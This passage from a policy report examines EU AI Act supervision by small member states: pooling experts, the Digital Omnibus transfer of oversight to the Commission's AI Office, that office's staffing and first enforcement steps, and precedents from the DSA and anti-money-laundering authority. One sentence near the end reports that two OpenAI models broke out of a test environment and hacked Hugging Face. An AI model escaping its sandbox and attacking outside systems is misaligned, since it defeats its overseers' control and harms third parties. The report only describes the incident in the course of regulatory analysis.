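Market surveillance authorities from across the EU met in Rome in the first half of 2026, according to a notice from Malta's data protection commissioner, IDPC (2026). Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency hosted the meeting. The participants belong to the administrative cooperation group for the AI Act, the AI Board's standing subgroup for market surveillance. They discussed common tools and methods for evaluating AI systems, ways to build their skills, and the supervision of advanced AI.

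Both of Malta's AI authorities sent a representative to the meeting. The two volunteered to report on the group discussions and then compiled overviews of how prepared the member states were. This was a clever use of two people's time, because whoever writes the summary learns what everyone else is doing. However, the notice is Malta's own account and describes no finished tool or joint case. The meeting did not give any authority more engineers, but it is good evidence that the officials know each other, which will make later requests for help easier.

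The Board can also create subgroups for particular subjects. Each new subgroup helps a small authority but also adds to the meetings its staff have to attend.

Ireland is trying to pool expertise at home through a central AI office, a plan the government announced in 2025 (Law Society Gazette, *AI office to be central authority for EU act*, 2025). Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, researchers at Irish universities, had suggested going further in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025). They argued that a single AI authority could build expertise for every sector and spare companies inconsistent answers. Their alternative was a formal forum where the separate regulators would cooperate.

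The Irish government kept the separate regulators and let them borrow experts from the central office. An Irish engineer has clear advantages over an expert from Brussels, since the engineer works under the same legal system as the regulator and can more easily stay with a case until the appeal. It is unclear whether the office has lent anyone yet.

Neighbouring states could do something similar across borders. The AI Act already lets them run a sandbox together. The Omnibus lets them adopt joint rules for real-world testing of AI in products such as cars and machinery, according to EUR-Lex. It is unclear how far the Baltic, Nordic or Benelux states have gone in sharing staff for supervision.

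The Baltic states, which together have about as many people as Denmark, would have a lot to gain from sharing engineers. Suppose each had one engineer with 200 working days a year, and each case took 60 of those days, as in the earlier example. Separately, they could finish three cases each, or nine in total. Together they could finish ten, a gain that would hardly justify a treaty. They would benefit more if an engineer resigned, because a country on its own could then do no testing, while the shared team could still finish six cases a year. The engineers could also specialise, for instance in language models or medical images.

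Language would limit the savings, because an Estonian engineer could run a test on the Latvian housing tool but would struggle to read the company's internal messages. The three governments would also have to agree on whose cases to handle first. An agreement to lend engineers for a fixed number of days each year would be easier to negotiate than a joint authority, and would avoid the question of which country's courts would hear appeals.

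### What an authority cannot borrow

Outside experts can't take decisions for an authority. In the Riga case, a Latvian official would still have to sign the order, and the authority would have to defend it. The company's lawyers would ask why the testers chose certain CVs and how they ruled out other explanations for the gap. A written opinion from the panel would carry some weight, but the panel's rules don't oblige its members to appear in national courts. If nobody at the authority could explain the test, the company might win even though the test was sound.

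An authority also needs some expertise before it can ask for more. If it wrote only "please check this tool for bias", the AI Office would probably reply with questions, and the Office's two weeks would not start until it had the answers. The official who writes the request has to know roughly what is wrong, which tests the authority has already tried and what kind of expert could help. An authority may therefore gain more from one good engineer on its staff than from access to ten outside ones, because it can't make much use of outside engineers without one of its own.

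The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start on the same day in all 27 states, so new authorities will run into the same difficulties in the same months, and demand for the panel's help will probably peak then. If 27 authorities each asked for help with one hiring tool, at least seven would have to wait even if the experts had no other work. The AI Office could shorten the queue by grouping similar requests and giving everyone the resulting test. It must consider every state's access to the panel when it decides on a request, so Germany should not be able to take all the places by asking first.

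The AI Office may also need help from the states. Under the amended Act, it can appoint experts and investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree, and it can ask an authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. National authorities must give it the assistance it needs to use its powers. The Irish authorities are likely to get such requests often, because many large technology companies have offices in Dublin. An authority with one engineer would have good reason not to lend that engineer to the AI Office, but a year on a major case in Brussels might also be the best training the engineer could get.

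## Moving supervision to the European Commission

The Digital Omnibus on AI moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the European Commission's AI Office. The office has been their only supervisor since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Many of these systems come from very large technology companies, which Malta's few AI specialists could hardly have investigated. But if the AI Office does nothing about one of these systems, Malta can no longer step in.

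### The old and new Article 75

Under the original Act, the Commission supervised models and national authorities supervised most systems, but Article 75 made an exception for systems whose provider had also built the underlying model. The original text, reproduced alongside the new one in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, gave the Commission's AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" such systems, including all the powers of a market surveillance authority. The Act's preamble placed this supervision at EU level, but the article did not expressly exclude national authorities.

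The original wording left two gaps in the Commission's supervision. A company that developed its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another could argue that the two had different providers, which would have put the chatbot under national supervision. National authorities also supervised the AI inside a social network or search engine, unless it ran on the company's own general-purpose model. The Commission already supervised the largest of these services under the Digital Services Act.

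The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), closed both gaps. It makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. It also gives the office sole charge of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

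National authorities keep four kinds of system even when one company built both the system and the model:

- AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act, such as medical devices and lifts
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

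These exceptions do not apply to AI in the largest platforms and search engines.

The exception for police, borders and finance is badly drafted. It applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions. Read literally, the condition would leave the police with no exception. AKOS, Slovenia's telecoms regulator and one of the country's AI supervisors, applies the condition only to financial institutions in its summary of the law, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament and the Council surely intended that reading.

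### Three products under both versions

The effect of the change depends on who built the product and who uses it. Suppose an American company develops a model and sells its own assistant based on it. The AI Office could already supervise this company, and the Omnibus made it the only authority that can. If the assistant gives older job applicants lower scores, the Latvian authority can neither order the company to correct it nor ban it in Latvia. The Latvian authority can still act against a supermarket that uses the assistant to rank applicants, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's group.

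The AI Office is responsible for supervising ChatGPT because OpenAI built both the assistant and its models, and because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as Uuk reported in October 2026.

Suppose a Maltese start-up sells a hiring tool built on an American company's model. National authorities supervise the tool, and those in Malta and in the other states where it is sold can act. If the American company bought the start-up, the AI Office would take over, even if the software stayed the same. Article 75 has no rule for national investigations already under way, so the purchase could interrupt a case the Maltese authority had worked on for a year.

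Who supervises a police system depends on who provides it. If a police force uses a licensed model to build a tool for assessing evidence, national authorities supervise the tool under both versions. If the force buys the tool from the model's developer, the exception does not apply, because the provider is a company. The AI Office then supervises the developer, and the national authority supervises the police.

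AKOS describes the exception as covering systems "used by" law enforcement, but the exception in the regulation covers systems "provided by" law enforcement. A Slovenian official who relied on AKOS's description could open a case that the European Commission should handle. The exception matters only if a police authority has its own general-purpose model, and few smaller states are likely to have such an authority.

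| Product | Original Article 75 | Amended Article 75 | Work left for the national authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company's own assistant | AI Office has powers, but not expressly alone | AI Office alone supervises the company | Employers and others that use it |
| Maltese hiring tool on another firm's model | National authorities | National authorities | The tool's provider and its users |
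| Police tool built by the police on a licensed model | National authorities | National authorities | The police as provider and user |
| Police tool bought from the model's developer | AI Office has powers, but not expressly alone | AI Office alone supervises the developer | The police as user |

### The work small states keep

Small states keep most of their work. Their authorities still supervise nearly all deployers, systems built on another company's model, and systems that use no general-purpose model, such as an insurer's program for pricing life policies. The Riga case would proceed as before. Every state still needs a notifying authority and a sandbox.

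The Commission estimated that supervising the transferred systems nationally would take 117 full-time posts across the EU, while the AI Office could do it with 53. It gave national diplomats these figures in a December 2025 presentation, published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The national total averages a little over four posts per state. Not needing those posts would be a real saving for Malta, although a small state might never have created them. The Commission had an interest in a favourable comparison, but one team could plausibly need fewer people than 27 teams studying the same assistant.

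The exceptions leave small states with some of the hardest cases. If an American developer sells a system that helps keep Estonia's electricity grid safe, the Estonian authority has to supervise that developer, and the AI Office is responsible only for the underlying model. The case would require knowledge of power networks as well as AI, and the company could afford a much larger legal team than Estonia could.

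The Omnibus also gave national authorities new work for the Commission. Besides helping with inspections, they must assist when the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system. When the office requests information from a company, it sends a copy of the request to the authority in the state where the company or its legal representative is based. Reading these copies takes little time, but dealing with follow-up questions may take more.

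A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of breaking the law can ask the Office to act. The authority must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and its reasons, and send the request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it opens a case, it must report major developments, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the case. An authority with one engineer can probably write a decent request, which is far less work than investigating the company.

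### How the AI Office can investigate a company

The AI Office can open an investigation after a complaint, a national request or its own research. It can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request but faces a fine for a false answer. If it ignores a formal decision, the office can impose daily penalties. National governments set out this distinction in their negotiations and gave inspectors powers similar to those in competition cases, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

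During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help and, where appropriate, call in the police. Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or ask to see the AI Office's file.

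The office must give the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the law. It can then order corrections and impose fines up to the same limits as national authorities. It can also charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the company delays complying. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, compared with the €12,000 that Malta can charge. The office can also close a case by making the company's promises binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them.

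Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office can recover its full supervision costs from a company it finds in breach. This money could eventually pay for some of the office's staff, but the office has to pay them throughout an investigation before it can recover anything.

The detailed procedure is only partly in place. The Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July, shortly before it gained enforcement powers over models. The draft regulation covered evaluations of general-purpose models and the steps before fining their providers, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

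The rules for cases about AI systems were still a draft in November. They cover companies' access to the evidence in the case file and limitation periods, which set how long the AI Office has to act. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš supported both parts but asked for equal treatment over time limits and stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

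Protecting outsiders matters a lot for systems like these, because a former employee or a small business customer may be the only person outside the company who knows about a fault. The AI Office can use its powers before the Commission adopts the detailed rules, but a company would then have more grounds to dispute how the Office handled the file.

### What the Commission, Parliament and governments wanted

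The Commission first proposed the transfer in November 2025. A Council of the EU paper describes the aim as centralising oversight of "a large number" of systems with the AI Office. The main reason, given in the preamble to the Omnibus, is that the Commission already supervises the models and the largest platforms, so one supervisor can look at the model, the product and the platform together. An official who already knows a company's model should need less time to understand the company's assistant. Ireland's long GDPR cases also made it easier to argue that the EU should deal with the largest companies itself.

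However, the preamble limits the benefit for platforms. The AI Office may use information from a Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case only if the company agrees, and the same applies in the other direction. Two Commission teams could therefore ask the same company for the same documents. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has recommended that the teams connect their risk assessments of ChatGPT, according to Uuk.

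The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes a stronger AI Office under the Omnibus, with "adequate human, financial and technical resources", while national authorities continue to oversee systems that already have specialised supervision. Parliament adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package, including the popular ban on sexual deepfakes, so the result is weak evidence of how many wanted more supervision by the Commission.

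National governments pressed for limits on the AI Office's powers, but smaller states also had other concerns. Eight of the twelve sent written comments in February 2026, during the European Parliament and Council negotiations. The general remarks by Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland and Slovenia covered deadlines, guidance and new bans, but not the AI Office. Denmark was positive about the draft overall. Finland did not want additions that would delay it. Estonia was still working out its position and asked which implementation problems the amendments were meant to solve.

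Ireland suggested considering a German idea to extend the deadline for setting up national supervision, or to have a pause before the Commission started infringement proceedings. Ireland had already appointed its 15 authorities by then, so even a state that had met the deadline on paper seems to have seen a need for more time.

In early 2024, Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked the Commission to assure them that the new AI Office would have enough staff, according to Euronews (2024). The Commission replied that the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027 had not provided for extra money.

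### The case against centralising

Commission officials in Brussels work far from most people who use these products and may lack local knowledge, such as which Latvian schools reveal an applicant's age, even though the Commission has translators for every official language. Incident reports may also fail to reach the country where the harm occurred. Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which passes the information to the state where the provider or its representative is based. If an assistant harms someone in Latvia and its provider is based in Dublin, the Act requires the office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Latvian one.

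Many cases will also need two supervisors, one for the assistant's provider and one for the employer that uses it. The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out tasks over long periods with little human involvement. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of supervision between national authorities and the AI Office and could delay intervention. If an agent wrongly rejects job applicants by email on an employer's behalf, the cause may be its design, its instructions or both.

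The Commission also faces political pressure. It negotiates trade agreements, proposes laws and promotes European industry, and its president depends on the support of Parliament and national governments. According to a September 2026 New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs. It is reasonable for politicians to weigh those costs, but a supervisor should be able to open a case without doing so.

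When governments asked whether the AI Office was independent enough, the Commission replied that it only had the powers of a market surveillance authority and was not one itself, so the independence requirements for national authorities did not apply to it. It also noted that it already enforces competition law. The Commission may be right about the law, but the concern remains because a company could still lobby commissioners over a case. The GDPR, by contrast, bars data protection authorities from taking instructions from anyone.

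The AI Office has the same double role as Malta's authority. The European Commission says the office both enforces the rules for models and promotes "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". One of its six units works on excellence in AI and robotics.

National authorities also face pressure, and a large technology company might have less influence in Brussels than in Dublin. But the United States can threaten the whole EU with tariffs over a case, and Ireland's data protection authority, unlike the Commission, can say that it takes no part in trade talks.

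The greatest danger is that one inactive supervisor can again block a case for everyone. The AI Board cannot overrule the AI Office the way the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland's regulator, and Article 75 has no emergency exception, like the one in the GDPR, that would let Latvia act alone. A government could sue the Commission in the EU courts for failing to act, but the case would probably take years.

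### How many people the AI Office has

Reports on the AI Office's staff often mix up the whole office with the unit that checks advanced models.

| Number | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | Before August 2026 | The whole AI Office, including research and industrial policy |
| More than 40 | Before August 2026 | The AI Safety unit |
| 36 | July 2026 | The unit that evaluates advanced models |
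| 160 | By 2030 | Eight think tanks' target, apparently for the team of 36 |
| 53 | Commission request, December 2025 | Posts for supervising AI systems under Article 75, including 15 filled by moving existing staff |
| 38 | July 2026 | A new team for the AI Office |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the totals for the office and its AI Safety unit in a parliamentary answer, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has grown slowly. The Commission had already announced more than 140 staff in May 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

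The figure of 36 comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It counts the staff of the unit responsible for using the Commission's new powers over advanced models, such as demanding documents, evaluating models and requesting access to them. This is probably the AI Safety unit, counted at a different time or without support staff. Thirty-six people is few for this work, but they are not the only people enforcing the AI Act in Europe.

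Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase its staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. The article compares that target with the team of 36 officials working on the AI Act, which would more than quadruple. This comparison makes sense because the whole office already had more than 140 people. AI Founders expects enforcement to depend mainly on complaints until the team grows.

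Perhaps none of these people work on the systems that the Omnibus moved to Brussels. The best guide to staffing for that work is the Commission's request for 53 posts. It planned to fill 15 of them from within, which leaves 38 new posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a team of the same size at the end of July. These may be the same posts, but the new team was announced after several AI security incidents and could spend much of its time on models rather than those systems.

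Under the assumptions in the earlier example of a sixty-person authority, an office of 53 people could finish about 63 cases a year if each took 150 days of work, which would be plenty. But a case against one of the world's largest companies could easily take 1,000 days, and the office would then finish only about nine a year. It could reasonably choose to investigate a few products with many users, but it would then be unlikely to investigate a fault that affects only Latvian speakers.

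The Commission's AI Office also has difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had moved that year to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so Parliament and governments can still give it less than it needs. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, the last month of the current EU budget plan.

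### The first enforcement steps

In its first known steps, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 August 2026, according to the trade site Forkast. The date may be wrong, because it was a Saturday. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other copyright and transparency. The office had also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and had imposed no fines in the first month.

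Writing to 30 companies at once is a sensible start for a small team, which can then compare the answers and decide where to look first. It is harder to judge whether the team can check those answers. A fine in the first month would have been more worrying than no fine, because companies must have a chance to respond.

An incident in July shows how quickly models can take up the office's attention. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Stan reported. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article, it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. A biased assistant is unlikely to create similar political pressure, so a case about one could wait a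 long time if the same engineers handle both kinds of case.

### Earlier transfers of supervision to the EU

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent, because under it the Commission enforces the largest platforms' duties to assess and reduce risks to society. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. The fine concerned misleading blue check marks, X's advertising database and researchers' access to data. The parts of the case about illegal content and disinformation continued.

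The X case took almost two years, about as long as the faster Irish GDPR cases and much less time than Ireland's investigation of Google. The TikTok case in 2024 was quicker, as the Commission needed 105 days to obtain a binding promise that the company would withdraw a scheme paying users to watch videos. A central supervisor can therefore get results, particularly when a company prefers to settle. But the Commission had 270 staff for the Digital Services Act, five times as many as it requested for supervising AI systems under Article 75.

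The law also drew the Commission into a dispute with the United States. American officials called the fine on X an attack on an American company. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The Commission had imposed the fine despite earlier American criticism, but nobody outside the Commission can tell whether that criticism affected the timing or the amount.

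The EU set up its anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt in response to failures in national supervision, several of them in small states. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from customers abroad, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of the Danish bank Danske. In 2018 the European Banking Authority (EBA) found that Malta's anti-money-laundering unit had broken EU law in supervising Pilatus Bank. A year later, the EBA's board, made up mainly of national supervisors, rejected a proposed finding against the Danish and Estonian authorities over Danske. That vote is a reason for caution about relying on the AI Board to criticise its own members.

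The anti-money-laundering authority began work in 2025 but will not supervise banks directly until 2028, so it has no results yet. It has two possible advantages over the AI Office: it is a separate agency with guarantees of independence, and it plans to have more than 400 staff while directly supervising about 40 high-risk financial groups. Many of those staff will write rules or coordinate national authorities, so each group will have well under ten supervisors.

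Its direct supervision will use joint teams of EU and national officials. For a small state, that could be better than handing over a case completely, because an Estonian supervisor would learn from working on a large bank and could tell colleagues in Frankfurt how the local branch operates. The AI Office can already appoint national experts to its investigations if their authorities agree, but it does not have to include anyone from the countries where people use the product.
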